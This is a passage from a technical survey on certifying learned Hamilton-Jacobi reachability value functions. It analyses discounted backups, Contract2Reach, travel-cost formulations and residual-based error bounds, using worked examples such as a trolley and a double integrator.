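with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the missing contraction as the reason for the discount, and discounted safety backups remain in use, for instance in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026).

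T is a contraction. Subtracting its outputs for two functions cancels the (1 − γ) · l terms. The minimum and the maximum are non-expansive, so the remaining terms differ by at most γ times the greatest distance between the two functions. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated backups converge to it from any bounded starting function.

The same property turns a residual into an error bound. Let V_γ be the fixed point, let W be a learned function whose residual is at most δ at every state, and write ‖·‖ for the greatest absolute value over all states. Then

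‖W − V_γ‖ ≤ ‖W − T[W]‖ + ‖T[W] − T[V_γ]‖ ≤ δ + γ · ‖W − V_γ‖

and therefore

‖W − V_γ‖ ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. Without discounting, a residual of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over 100 steps, so discounting in effect caps the number of steps that count at 1/(1 − γ).

The bound cannot be improved in general. On the trolley, the constant −1 no longer solves the equation exactly, but with γ = 0.99 its residual is only 0.02. Far from the wall, V_γ is close to +1, so the constant's error approaches 2, which equals the bound 0.02/(1 − 0.99). A learner can still settle near a constant with a small loss.

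### The fixed point lies on the unsafe side

The bound measures the distance to V_γ, but safety depends on the true undiscounted value V. Applying T to V gives (1 − γ) · l + γV, because V already equals the minimum inside T. This result is at least V because l is at least V. Raising the input of T never lowers its output, so applying T again keeps the result at or above V. The repeated backups converge to V_γ, so V_γ ≥ V at every state.

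The trolley shows how much this matters. Away from the wall, the equation for the fixed point is V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) + γ · V_γ(x − 1), and V_γ(0) = −1, so

V_γ(x) = 1 − 2γˣ

With γ = 0.99 this is positive from 69 metres onwards. The trolley is certain to crash from any of these positions, so the discounted value wrongly classifies them as safe, even when the learner makes no error.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. On that reading, the trolley counts as safe once the episode is more likely than not to end before the crash. Raising γ moves the first false-safe state further away, but it also loosens the error bound:

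| γ | Distance at which the exact V_γ first calls the trolley safe | Bound δ/(1 − γ) for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 metres | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 metres | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 metres | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 metres | 100 |

The choice of margin matters too. If the margin at the wall is −0.1 instead of −1, the failure set is the same, but with γ = 0.99 the trolley already looks safe at 10 metres.

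In practice, learners raise γ towards 1 during training. As γ approaches 1, V_γ converges to the true value, but the contraction weakens. Chen and colleagues describe training stability and accuracy as inherently coupled through γ.

The error bound for a certificate is the sum of the two error terms. At 100 metres, V_γ is too high by 2(1 − γ¹⁰⁰), and the learned function may be higher still by δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01, the sum exceeds 2 for every γ, so the bound is vacuous. Without a discount, the chain of inequalities limits the overestimate to 1.01. With δ = 0.0001, the best γ gives a bound of about 0.28, compared with 0.01 without a discount. Discounting therefore weakens the guarantee against false-safe states if the number of steps to failure has a known limit. It helps in training because it gives the learner a single target and rules out exact solutions far below the true value.

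### Shrinking the margin over time

An earlier kind of discount keeps the sign correct. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, multiply the margin at time step t by γᵗ before taking the lowest value. The backup becomes

min{ l(x), γ · max (over u) of V(x⁺) }

which is again a contraction with factor γ. Jingqi Li and co-authors discount a reach-avoid value function in a similar way, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discounts an accumulated cost instead of the margin.

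Multiplying by γᵗ doesn't change the sign of a margin, so every state from which the system must reach a negative margin has a negative value. But over an infinite horizon, γᵗ shrinks any bounded positive margin toward zero, so a state that can stay safe forever has a value of zero, and zero has to count as safe.

The exact function has the right sign, but a learned function can easily get it wrong. On the trolley, the value at distance x is −γˣ. With γ = 0.95 and 200 metres to go, that is about −0.000035. To separate this state from a safe one with a value of zero, the learned function needs a uniform error below about 0.000018. The bound δ/(1 − γ) guarantees this only if the residual δ is below 0.0000009. Raising γ to about 0.995, the best value for 200 steps, allows a residual of 0.0009. Without a discount, any residual below about 0.005 keeps the learned value negative at 200 metres.

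The flat value is also a problem for safety filters. Choi and colleagues point out that its gradient is zero throughout the safe set, so it cannot constrain the control there. Making the margin grow with time instead would avoid the flattening, but over an infinite horizon the value can then become unbounded or discontinuous.

Choosing a different margin does not fix the problem for either discount. Ganai and colleagues observe that the two backups are identical when the margin only records whether a violation occurs. With a margin of 0 at safe states and −1 at the wall, Fisac's version has no positive margin to mix in, so it no longer gives unsafe states positive values. Its value on the trolley is then also −γˣ, and the gap between safe and unsafe values vanishes in the same way.

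### Looking further ahead

The one-step backup contracts slowly because almost all of its target comes from the learner's own estimate. Chen and colleagues reduce that share by using longer stretches of recorded trajectory. For each target, they draw a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and take the worst margin over those steps. They include the learned value at the end of the stretch only with probability sⁿ, where s is a constant just below 1. The contraction factor is the average of sⁿ. With λ = s = 0.99, the average stretch is 100 steps and the contraction factor is about 0.50.

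On the trolley, the exact solution of this equation first turns positive at 167 metres, compared with 69 metres for the discounted backup with γ = 0.99. The bias is in the same direction, and *λ-Reachability* proves that the fixed point is never more pessimistic than the true value. The tradeoff is still much better than with the discounted backup, because the blind range begins more than twice as far away and the error bound falls from 100δ to about 2δ.

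Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Among states from which the robot later fell or was hit, they measured the share that the learned value had classified as safe. For the discounted one-step backup, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the share was 49% on flat ground, 60% on rough ground and 60% when the robot had to avoid thrown balls. With the new method at λ = 0.99, the shares were 0.2%, 6% and 6%. The gap was smaller on the real robot, where the share was still 20% on flat ground and 31% in the ball task with the new method, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted backup.

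The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from weakening the discount. Chen and colleagues also ran a one-step variant (λ = 0), which they describe as having γ = 1, and it did about as badly as the discounted backup. But with n always equal to 1, the average target in their equation is exactly Fisac's backup with γ = s, so if the variant kept their usual s = 0.99, it was discounted too. Lowering s with λ fixed is more informative. On flat ground, this raised the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 0.2% at s = 0.99 to 18% at s = 0.5, as expected from the direction of the bias.

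The method learns the value of one fixed controller, so its targets contain no maximum over controls. It also needs trajectories long enough to include the failures it must predict.

### A contraction without a discount

In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtain a contraction from how they discretise the variational inequality. They target the undiscounted finite-horizon value for systems without a disturbance.

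The method uses two step sizes, both measured in seconds. The time step Δt separates the stored slices of the value function, so that slice V_i belongs to a time-to-go of iΔt and V₀ = l. The space step Δs is how far the dynamics run forward when the method estimates the Hamiltonian. Where the worst moment is still ahead, the equation requires ∂V/∂τ = H. Replacing both sides by finite differences gives

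(V_i(x) − V_{i−1}(x)) / Δt = (max (over u) of V_i(x + f(x, u) · Δs) − V_i(x)) / Δs

The unknown slice V_i appears on both sides. Solving for V_i(x) and restoring the cap at l gives

V_i(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − β) · V_{i−1}(x) + β · max (over u) of V_i(x + f(x, u) · Δs) }

with

β = Δt / (Δt + Δs)

For a given previous slice, the right-hand side is a contraction in V_i with factor β, because V_i appears only in the second term. Fisac's backup also gives the unknown function a weight below one, but it gives the remaining weight to the present margin, which pulls the value upwards. Here the remaining weight goes to the previous slice, which the method has already computed, as the equation requires. The constant solutions also disappear, because each slice depends on the one before it and the first slice is l.

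Halving both step sizes leaves β unchanged, so the discretisation can become arbitrarily fine without weakening the contraction. A discounted backup becomes accurate only as γ approaches 1, which weakens its contraction. Reducing Δs alone also weakens the contraction. With Δt fixed at 0.02 seconds, β rises from 0.8 at Δs = 0.005 to 0.95 at Δs = 0.001.

The convergence theorem in *Contract2Reach* assumes that the dynamics are bounded and Lipschitz in the state, and that the margin is bounded and Lipschitz. Under these assumptions, the exact solutions of the scheme converge to the viscosity solution, uniformly on every bounded region, as both step sizes go to zero in any ratio. The proof uses a result of Barles and Souganidis that requires four properties. The scheme must be monotone, meaning that raising its inputs never lowers its output. Its solutions must stay bounded, and they do, between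 the minimum and maximum of l. On smooth functions, the scheme must approach the variational inequality as the steps shrink. Finally, the variational inequality must satisfy a comparison principle.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but the trolley example suggests one. Expanding the scheme without controls shows that each slice averages over a random number of space steps. The total simulated time then has the correct mean, T, and a standard deviation of √(T(Δt + Δs)), which is 0.16 seconds for T = 1 second and the step sizes used in the experiments. The scheme therefore turns the sudden drop in value between trolleys that crash just before the horizon and those that crash just after it into a ramp of roughly that width. Cutting both step sizes to a quarter only halves the ramp's width.

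### How errors add up across slices

A network does not solve the scheme exactly. For the error that remains, Lee and colleagues cite a standard bound from approximate dynamic programming. Suppose that every iteration fits its target to within δ at all states, and that the chosen controls fall short of the best by at most ε in the backup. In the long run, the value of the resulting controller then differs from the optimum by at most

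(ε + 2βδ) / (1 − β)²

With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.08 for β = 0.5 and 2.8 for β = 0.9. The bound is very sensitive to β because of the square in its denominator.

This bound covers the controller's performance within one slice of the scheme. It does not cover the learned function itself, whose sign a safety certificate uses. If the previous slice is exact, the earlier contraction argument gives a smaller bound of δ/(1 − β) on the error in that function.

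In reality the previous slice is also learned, and *Contract2Reach* does not work out how the errors add. The calculation is short. Let e_i be the greatest error in slice i, and let δ now be the greatest residual of the learned slice in the scheme. The previous slice enters with weight 1 − β and the current one with weight β, so

e_i ≤ δ + (1 − β) · e_{i−1} + β · e_i

and therefore

e_i ≤ e_{i−1} + δ / (1 − β)

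Each slice adds at most δ/(1 − β), and the error it inherits does not shrink. The contraction acts within a slice and has no effect from one slice to the next. For δ = ε = 0.01 the bounds are:

| β | Controller's value, one slice | Learned function, one slice | Learned function, 50 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 5.0 |

Substituting the definition of β shows where the total comes from. Over a horizon T, the error is at most

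e₀ + δ · T · (1/Δt + 1/Δs)

A plain undiscounted backup with time step Δs can accumulate an error of up to δ · T/Δs over the same horizon. The worst-case bound for Contract2Reach is slightly larger than the plain backup's bound at the finer step and, when β = 0.8, five times its bound at the coarser step. A plain backup from one frozen slice to the next also gives each network a fixed target, so a finite-horizon method does not strictly need a contraction. Here, the contraction lets the method follow the dynamics in fine steps while training fewer networks.

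Smaller steps reduce the discretisation error but increase this bound. The total goes to zero only if the residual in each slice shrinks faster than the step sizes.

### What the experiments measured

Lee and colleagues trained a separate network for each slice, 51 or 61 in all, and froze each one before starting the next. They used β = 0.8 throughout. To compute a training target, they followed a simulated trajectory for four space steps before using the prediction of the network being trained, which reduced that prediction's weight to 0.8⁴, or 0.41. In the two larger problems, they computed a second target by following a trajectory for up to 40 or 80 space steps and then using a frozen network's prediction. They trained on the lower of the two targets, which should reduce false-safe states. The loss is a soft version of the largest squared error in the batch, so rare large errors count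 for more than in an average.

The test problems were a vertical drone between floor and ceiling, a 13-dimensional quadrotor avoiding a cylinder, and a 40-dimensional system in which one variable influences 39 others. The last is a goal-reaching problem, so a "false-safe" state there is one from which the controller misses the target that the network predicts it will reach. To score each network, Lee and colleagues simulated its controller from a million random starting states. They compared the method with several others, including the one that Feng and colleagues built on model predictive control. Each method used its best learning rate:

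| System | False-safe share, Contract2Reach | False-safe share, Feng and colleagues | Overlap with the controller's true set, Contract2Reach | Overlap, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0.06% | 1.41% | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| 13-dimensional quadrotor | 0.24% | 0.14% | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 40-dimensional system | 3.04% | 0.25% | 0.963 | 0.983 |

The 40-dimensional system has a nearly analytic solution, so Lee and colleagues could also compare boundaries on 100 two-dimensional cross-sections. The method of Feng and colleagues produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72% of them, compared with 27% for Contract2Reach. On some cross-sections it placed every state in the same class. The regions where these errors occur fill a negligible part of the 40-dimensional volume, so a method can score well by volume on a million random states and still get the boundary badly wrong.

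*Contract2Reach* does not certify any of these networks. Lee and colleagues state that their convergence theorem applies to exact solutions of the scheme, and they treat the networks' error separately. They report no uniform bound on the residual, so neither the dynamic programming bound nor the sum over slices can be evaluated. Simulations on all three problems also found states that the network had wrongly classified as safe or as able to reach the target.

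## Replacing the extremum over time by an accumulated cost

Discounted safety backups and Contract2Reach both keep the minimum over time. Another option is to remove it and add up a cost along the trajectory, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Choose a charge h(x) that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and total it with a discount rate λ per second (unrelated to the λ in *λ-Reachability*):

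W(τ, x) = sup (over control signals) ∫₀^τ e^(−λr) · h(x(r)) dr

A trajectory that never fails has a total of zero. Once a trajectory enters the failure set, its total becomes negative and cannot return to zero. W is therefore negative where failure is unavoidable and zero where the control can keep the system safe. As with the shrinking margin, the discount does not change the sign.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this travel cost for goal-reaching problems, where the control minimises the total cost and a negative value means that the control can reach the target. They prove that the sign is correct for any discount rate, which is not true of Fisac's backup.

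The running cost has to be zero outside the failure set. If time in safe states reduced the accumulated cost, a long safe stretch could outweigh a brief failure. A minimum over time does not have this problem, because later values can never raise it.

W satisfies an ordinary equation instead of a variational inequality:

∂W/∂τ = H(x, ∇W) + h(x) − λW, with W(0, x) = 0

The comparison with the margin l has disappeared. The discounted backup is also a contraction, and its fixed point is W itself.

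The size of W depends on how long a failure lasts. Suppose the trolley rolls at one metre per second, stays at the wall after the crash, and incurs a penalty of 1 per second there. With λ = 0.01 and no time limit, W at 200 metres from the wall is −100 · e⁻² ≈ −13.5. If the trolley breaks through and leaves the failure set after one second, W is −0.13. A short collision can be as serious as a long one, but a much smaller approximation error can hide it.

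### What a constant error does to the equation

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, use the travel cost to turn a bound on the residual into a bound on the value error. They start by adding a constant ε to the true value. The derivatives of W + ε are the same as those of W, so only the term λW changes:

∂(W + ε)/∂τ − H(x, ∇(W + ε)) − h(x) + λ(W + ε) = λε

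A shift of 0.1 leaves a residual of 0.1 at every state when λ = 1 and 0.01 when λ = 0.1. Without a discount, it leaves no residual, so only the condition at τ = 0 can reveal the shift.

Solanki and colleagues describe a uniform value error as exactly equivalent to a constant offset in the equation. This is true if the error is the same at every state, but an error that varies between −ε and ε can have a much larger residual. In the earlier ripple example, a value error of 0.01 changed the Hamiltonian by up to 10. Certification needs only the converse, which does hold in general. Given suitable boundary conditions, a residual between −λε and λε keeps the value error within ε.

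### Two routes to a uniform error

One route uses the Bellman backup. Let the system run for a step of σ seconds, add the charge over that step to the discounted learned value at its end, and optimise over the control. If the result differs from the learned value Wθ by at most δ at every state and time, contraction gives

|Wθ − W| ≤ δ / (1 − e^(−λσ))

With λ = 1 and σ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.0488, so a residual of 0.005 gives an error bound of 0.103.

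The other route works with the equation directly. Let ρ be the largest residual in the equation and ε₀ the largest value of |Wθ| at τ = 0, where W is zero. Then

|Wθ − W| ≤ max{ρ/λ, ε₀}

With ρ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.02, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the bound from 0.1 to 1. In the proof, lowering Wθ by the bound gives a viscosity subsolution, and raising it by the same amount gives a supersolution. The comparison principle then places W between them.

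The two bounds are nearly equal for short steps. Solanki and colleagues show in their paper on the travel cost that the backup residual divided by σ approaches the residual of the equation as σ shrinks. So δ is close to σρ, and since 1 − e^(−λσ) is close to λσ, δ/(1 − e^(−λσ)) is close to ρ/λ. A shorter step therefore reduces the backup residual without tightening the bound.

The routes differ in what a checker has to do. The backup requires a trajectory over the whole step, and it must end inside the region under study whatever the control does. The equation requires only the network's derivatives at a single point. Either way, a bound ε on the value error gives two sets around the true tube:

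{Wθ < −ε} ⊆ {W < 0} ⊆ {Wθ ≤ ε}

In a goal-reaching problem, states in the inner set can certainly reach the target, and states outside the outer set certainly cannot. In an avoidance problem, states in the inner set will certainly fail, and states outside the outer set are certified safe.

### The double-integrator experiment

Solanki and colleagues tested the equation route on a double integrator, a point on a line whose acceleration u is the control:

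ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, |u| ≤ 1

The target has radius 0.5, and the charge rises linearly from −0.5 at its centre to zero at its edge. The experiment uses λ = 1 and no time limit, so the value depends only on the state. The network has two hidden layers of 40 sine units and about 1,800 parameters. Training ran for 100,000 iterations on batches of 163,840 samples, with equal weight on the backup error and the residual of the equation. The residual uses the known dynamics, so the learning was not purely model-free.

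They then wrote the network and its gradient as exact formulas and gave them to dReal, a solver that can prove that no point in a region satisfies a given inequality. dReal searched for a state with −2.5 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 2.5 where the residual exceeds 0.1 in size, and reported that none exists, at a numerical precision of 10⁻⁸. With λ = 1, the corresponding bound on the value error is also 0.1. A separate grid solution differed from the network by about 0.01, mostly near the edges of the box and along the curve where the best control switches.

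When the solver finds a counterexample, the method can add it to the training data, but there is no guarantee that repeated training will produce a network that passes. Solanki and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.1 and call it conservative. They do not report the run time, the inner set or the outer set.

The tolerance of 0.1 is large for this problem. The lowest possible value is −0.5, for a system that rests at the centre of the target forever, so the tolerance is a fifth of the full range. A state that needs at least s seconds to reach the target has a value no lower than −0.5 · e⁻ˢ. Even if the network were exact, the inner set {Wθ < −0.1} would therefore exclude every state that needs more than ln 5, or 1.6, seconds. From the corner (2.5, 2.5), the target is at least 5.7 seconds away, so the true value lies between −0.002 and 0.

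More generally, if M is the largest magnitude of the charge per second, an exact network with a certified residual of ρ can identify only states that reach the target within ln(M/ρ)/λ seconds. A lower discount rate extends this range for the same residual, but it loosens the bound on the value error. It is also likely to make training harder, since Solanki and colleagues found in the earlier paper that the training loss fell faster at higher discount rates.

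### Trajectories that leave the box

The residual is certified only inside the box, but the value also depends on what happens after a trajectory leaves it. Checking the residual inside the box is therefore not enough without a separate condition on the box's sides, which the theorem behind the equation route does not include.

Suppose ẋ = 1 with no control, the box is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the target is x > 2. The running cost is −1 per second in the target and zero in the box, so Wθ = 0 satisfies the equation exactly throughout the box. The error bound would then be zero, but with discount rate λ = 1 the true value at x = 1 is about −0.37, because the system reaches the target one second later.

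The double integrator has the same problem. At the corner (2.5, 2.5), the position increases at 2.5 per second under any control, so the state leaves the box at once. The backup route also fails on this box because it requires trajectories to stay inside. The agreement with the grid solution suggests that the network is accurate, but the solver's result does not by itself prove an error bound of 0.1.

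For the inner set, one further check is enough: that Wθ is nowhere below −ε on the sides of the box, where ε = ρ/λ. Start from a state with Wθ < −ε and follow the control that lowers Wθ fastest. Outside the target, the residual bound gives

dWθ/dt ≤ λWθ + ρ = λ(Wθ + ε) < 0

So Wθ falls further below −ε, at an increasing rate. The trajectory cannot cross the sides, where Wθ is at least −ε. It also cannot stay in the box forever, because Wθ is continuous and so has a minimum on the closed box. It must therefore reach the target. Solanki and colleagues do not report this check, but a solver that can handle the residual should be able to handle the check too.

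### The outer set excludes nothing

The outer set has a problem that no boundary condition can fix. W is a total of charges that are never positive, so W ≤ 0 at every state. If the error bound holds, then

Wθ ≤ W + ε ≤ ε

at every state as well. The outer set {Wθ ≤ ε} is therefore the whole box. This is true for every network and every ε, so more training or a tighter residual would not help. Replacing ≤ with < in the definition would exclude only states where the error is exactly ε.

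The outer set contains every state, so it contains the true tube, as the theorem guarantees, but it rules nothing out. For goal-reaching, the certificate can therefore show that some states reach the target, but never that a state does not. For avoidance, it can identify some states that will fail, but it cannot certify that any state is safe.

No other threshold solves the problem. Safe states have a value of exactly zero, and in most problems some unsafe states have values arbitrarily close to zero. A uniform error bound, however small, therefore cannot separate safe states from unsafe ones.

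The double integrator would not have revealed this, because with no time limit the control can bring the point to rest at the centre from any position and speed. The true tube is therefore the entire plane, and the whole box is the correct answer. A fairer test would have a short horizon or an obstacle that some states can avoid.

The difficulty appeared in the earlier experiments on the travel cost. Solanki and colleagues solved a double integrator on a grid of 501 × 501 nodes and found the zero level "numerically degenerate", because the value is zero throughout the region outside the tube. To show the boundary, they drew the contour from a second solution that used the minimum over time. In another experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which had a mean error of 0.0215 and a largest error of 0.1006 against a grid solution. Errors of either size hide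 the difference between zero and a slightly negative value.

### The control, the disturbance and avoidance

The travel cost removes the extremum over time, but the best input must still be found. Both routes assume a formula for the control that solves this inner optimisation. The double integrator has one for the Hamiltonian because its control enters linearly. When no such formula is available, Solanki and colleagues let the solver search over controls as well as states, which remains sound but adds variables. The backup is harder than the equation here because it needs the best control signal over a whole step, which may differ from the best control at the start of the step.

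Neither paper includes a disturbance. The offset identity would still hold with one, because a constant has zero gradient and so does not affect the Hamiltonian. The comparison argument should also hold under standard assumptions. But the proofs about the sign of W cover only the single-player case, and Solanki and colleagues leave games with disturbances to future work.

They also say that their results carry over to avoidance if the control maximises instead of minimising, but this needs two more conditions. First, every control must make the charge negative inside the failure set, or the system could stay there without lowering the total. For goal-reaching, it is enough that some control makes the charge negative inside the target. Second, the velocities available to the control should form a convex set. Suppose ẋ = u, where u can only be −1 or +1, and every state except x = 0 is a failure,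 with a charge of −|x| up to some limit. Starting from 0, the system fails immediately under any control. But fast enough switching keeps the total arbitrarily close to zero, so W = 0 and the state looks safe. If u = 0 were available, the state would be safe, because the system could stay at 0.

### Restoring a gap between safe and unsafe

Other accumulated costs give safe and unsafe states different values. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) uses a running cost of 1 outside the target and stops accumulating it on first contact. If the control tries to delay failure, the value is the time until failure. The unsafe states for a horizon T are those with a value of at most T, so a learned value above T + ε certifies safety if its error is at most ε. *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running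 Cost Function* (2021) similarly uses non-zero level sets of one value function to obtain reachable sets for several cost limits.

The time to failure, however, can jump. Suppose a particle moves at unit speed towards a disc of radius 1 whose centre is three units ahead. If its path just touches the disc, it fails after about three seconds, but on a slightly higher path it misses the disc. If the calculation stops at ten seconds, the value jumps from 3 to 10, and every continuous network must be wrong by at least 3.5 seconds somewhere near the jump. The travel cost avoids this because it shrinks to zero as the path through the disc gets shorter. For the same reason, unsafe states near the boundary have almost the same travel cost as safe ones.

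The group that proposed the travel cost has also returned to an extremum over time. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* discounts the margin and takes its extremum along the trajectory instead of accumulating a cost. It describes the two approaches as complementary. Over a finite horizon, this formulation gives safe states a positive value. With λ = 1, a state that can keep a margin of at least 0.5 for one second has a value of at least 0.18, so any uniform error bound below 0.09 suffices to certify it.

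## From a residual checked everywhere to a bound on the value error

The residual bounds for the travel cost relied on a discount and could not certify any state as safe. Over a finite horizon, a similar bound holds for the original value function, which takes a minimum over time and has no discount. If a network's residual stays within a known limit at every state and time, its value error also has a known limit. The proof is short, but it is harder to check the residual everywhere and make it small enough for the bound to be useful.

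### The comparison principle

The argument is simplest with another form of the equation. A longer horizon can only lower the worst margin, so V never increases with the time-to-go τ. This leads to

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, ∇V)}, with V(0, x) = l(x)

When the dynamics and the margin do not change over time, this equation has the same viscosity solution as the variational inequality. The minimum with zero replaces the comparison with l.

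A differentiable function A is a subsolution if ∂A/∂τ ≤ min{0, H(x, ∇A)} everywhere, and a differentiable function B is a supersolution if it satisfies the reverse inequality everywhere. At kinks, the definitions use touching functions, as before. By the comparison principle, if A is a subsolution, B is a supersolution, and A ≤ B at τ = 0, then A ≤ B at every later τ.

For differentiable functions on a region where the maximum below exists away from the sides, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose A exceeds B somewhere. Then for a small enough η > 0, the function A − B − ητ has a positive maximum at some point (τ*, x*) with τ* > 0. At that point A and B have the same gradient p, and ∂A/∂τ exceeds ∂B/∂τ by at least η. But the two definitions give

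∂A/∂τ ≤ min{0, H(x*, p)} ≤ ∂B/∂τ

which is a contradiction.

The maximum over inputs cancels at this step. It is part of H, and H has the same value for both functions because their gradients agree. The proof therefore holds whichever input is best, even if several inputs tie.

Functions with kinks require more work. *User's Guide to Viscosity Solutions of Second Order Partial Differential Equations*, a standard introduction to the theory, covers the general comparison theorems. Their proofs compare A at a point x with B at a nearby point y, so they have to control the difference between H(x, p) and H(y, p). If the velocity f changes by at most L per unit change in x, the non-expansiveness of the maximum and minimum gives

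|H(x, p) − H(y, p)| ≤ L · |p| · |x − y|

and the proof can make the right-hand side as small as it needs.

### Shifting the learned function

Take a differentiable network Vθ with a terminal error of at most ε₁ and a residual of at most ε₂:

|Vθ(0, x) − l(x)| ≤ ε₁

|∂Vθ/∂τ − min{0, H(x, ∇Vθ)}| ≤ ε₂

Now lower it by an amount that grows with τ:

A = Vθ − ε₁ − ε₂τ

The amount does not depend on x, so A has the same gradient and the same Hamiltonian as Vθ. Its derivative in τ is lower by ε₂, which makes A a subsolution. A also starts at or below l, so A ≤ V. Raising Vθ by the same amount gives a supersolution at or above V. Together,

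|Vθ − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂τ

or ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) in clock time. With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 and two seconds to go, the value error is at most 0.11, and every state with Vθ > 0.11 is safe.

DeepReach uses the residual of the variational inequality, max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − l}. The same shift works, but the constant changes, because the second entry compares values instead of rates. If this residual is at most ε₂ in size, then

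|Vθ − V| ≤ max{ε₁, ε₂} + ε₂τ

Givens and colleagues prove a sharper upper bound for networks that equal l at τ = 0 and never exceed l. If ∂Vθ/∂τ − H is at most δ everywhere, such a network satisfies Vθ ≤ V + δτ.

The residual has to satisfy its limit at every point, and "almost every" is not enough. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, show what can happen otherwise. For problems without a disturbance, they prove that a Lipschitz function with the correct terminal values that solves the equation almost everywhere lies at or above V. The Hamiltonian is then a maximum of linear functions of the gradient, so it is convex, and convexity carries one of the two viscosity inequalities across every kink. Nothing carries the other one. The false solution W = y − min(τ, |x|) from the start is an example, and its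 error is on the unsafe side. (If there is a disturbance but no control, the mirror image of the argument puts such functions at or below V.)

Jang and Xiao also show where the missing residual is. Suppose a function never exceeds l but is too high by b at some state. If the system follows the function's recommended control from there, the integral along the trajectory of the amount by which ∂W/∂τ exceeds H is at least b. For the rounded version of W, the recommended control steers the system towards x = 0 and keeps it there, inside the thin strip where the residual is 1. A trajectory can therefore spend the whole horizon in a strip that random samples miss.

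The shift argument also assumes that the residual limit holds wherever trajectories go, so checking only a bounded box raises the same problem as for the travel cost. The problem is easier with a finite horizon. If the state never moves faster than F, then V(τ, x) depends only on states within Fτ of x, so the bound holds at every state at least Fτ from the sides of the box. In the one-dimensional example the speed is at most 1, so a residual checked for |x| ≤ 2 gives a valid bound for |x| ≤ 1.5 when half a unit of time remains.

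### Hofgard's convergence theorem

An earlier result by Hofgard has the same ingredients but gives no explicit bound. Hofgard shows that if a sequence of networks drives the DeepReach loss to zero, the networks converge uniformly to V. This requires the loss to be the largest terminal error plus a multiple of the largest residual. Hofgard cites work on related second-order equations, where a small average loss may not lead to the true solution.

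The theorem assumes that the inputs and the speed are bounded and that optimal trajectories stay within some compact set. It also assumes that V is a classical solution with a Lipschitz gradient, so it has no kinks. Each network exactly solves a slightly perturbed equation, where the perturbation is the network's residual. Hofgard takes upper and lower limits of the sequence of networks and shows that the upper limit is a subsolution and the lower limit a supersolution. The comparison principle then implies that both limits equal V.

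Hofgard leaves to future work how fast the networks converge and what happens without a classical solution. The shift argument gives the rate, max{ε₁, ε₂} + ε₂τ, and does not require V to be differentiable. However, dropping the differentiability assumption gains less than it appears to, as the last part of this section shows.

Rescaling the states to lie between −1 and 1 does not ensure that the condition on trajectories holds, although Hofgard writes that it does. Two aircraft can still fly apart and leave the box, so the theorem needs the same allowance for distance from the sides.

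### Error bounds for problems with a running cost

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) derives residual bounds for Lyapunov equations and for a class of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations. A Lyapunov equation describes a system without inputs that settles at an equilibrium, and its solution V is the total of a cost ω(x) along the system's trajectory. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations describe a controller that minimises total cost over an infinite horizon. The control enters the dynamics linearly and has no limits, and its cost is quadratic. Neither problem has a disturbance, a failure set or a minimum over time, so the results do not apply to safety value functions.

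With no discount and no final time, a uniform bound on the residual may give no bound on the value error. Liu's example is ẋ = −x with a residual of δ · log 2 / |log |x||, which is at most δ for |x| < 1/2. The state approaches zero exponentially, so |log |x|| grows linearly with time. The accumulated residual then grows like the integral of 1/t, which diverges for any δ > 0.

Liu therefore measures the residual relative to the running cost. For the Lyapunov equation, if |r(x)| ≤ ε · ω(x) everywhere with ε < 1, then

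|V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε · V(x)

where V̂ is the learned function. The proof integrates the residual along a trajectory and compares the result with the total cost. For the control problem, a similar condition gives the same relative bound on the optimal value. It also shows that the learned controller costs at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) more than the best one.

In tests on an inverted pendulum with two state variables, Liu proved these conditions with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that propagates bounds through the network. The residual and the running cost both vanish near the equilibrium, which makes them hard to compare directly, so Liu bounded the residual's second derivatives there. With 800 hidden units, the certified ε was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the Lyapunov equation and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the control problem. The latter means that the learned controller's total cost is at most about 0.03% above the optimum.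 The checks took 487 and 654 seconds, respectively, on one GPU.

A condition that bounds the residual relative to the running cost does not transfer to reachability. The minimum-over-time formulation has no running cost, and the travel-cost formulation has one that is zero outside the failure set, so the condition would require the residual to be exactly zero there. The pendulum problem also avoids switching, because its quadratic penalty makes the best control vary smoothly with the gradient. In a safety problem, limits on the inputs instead produce absolute values in the Hamiltonian.

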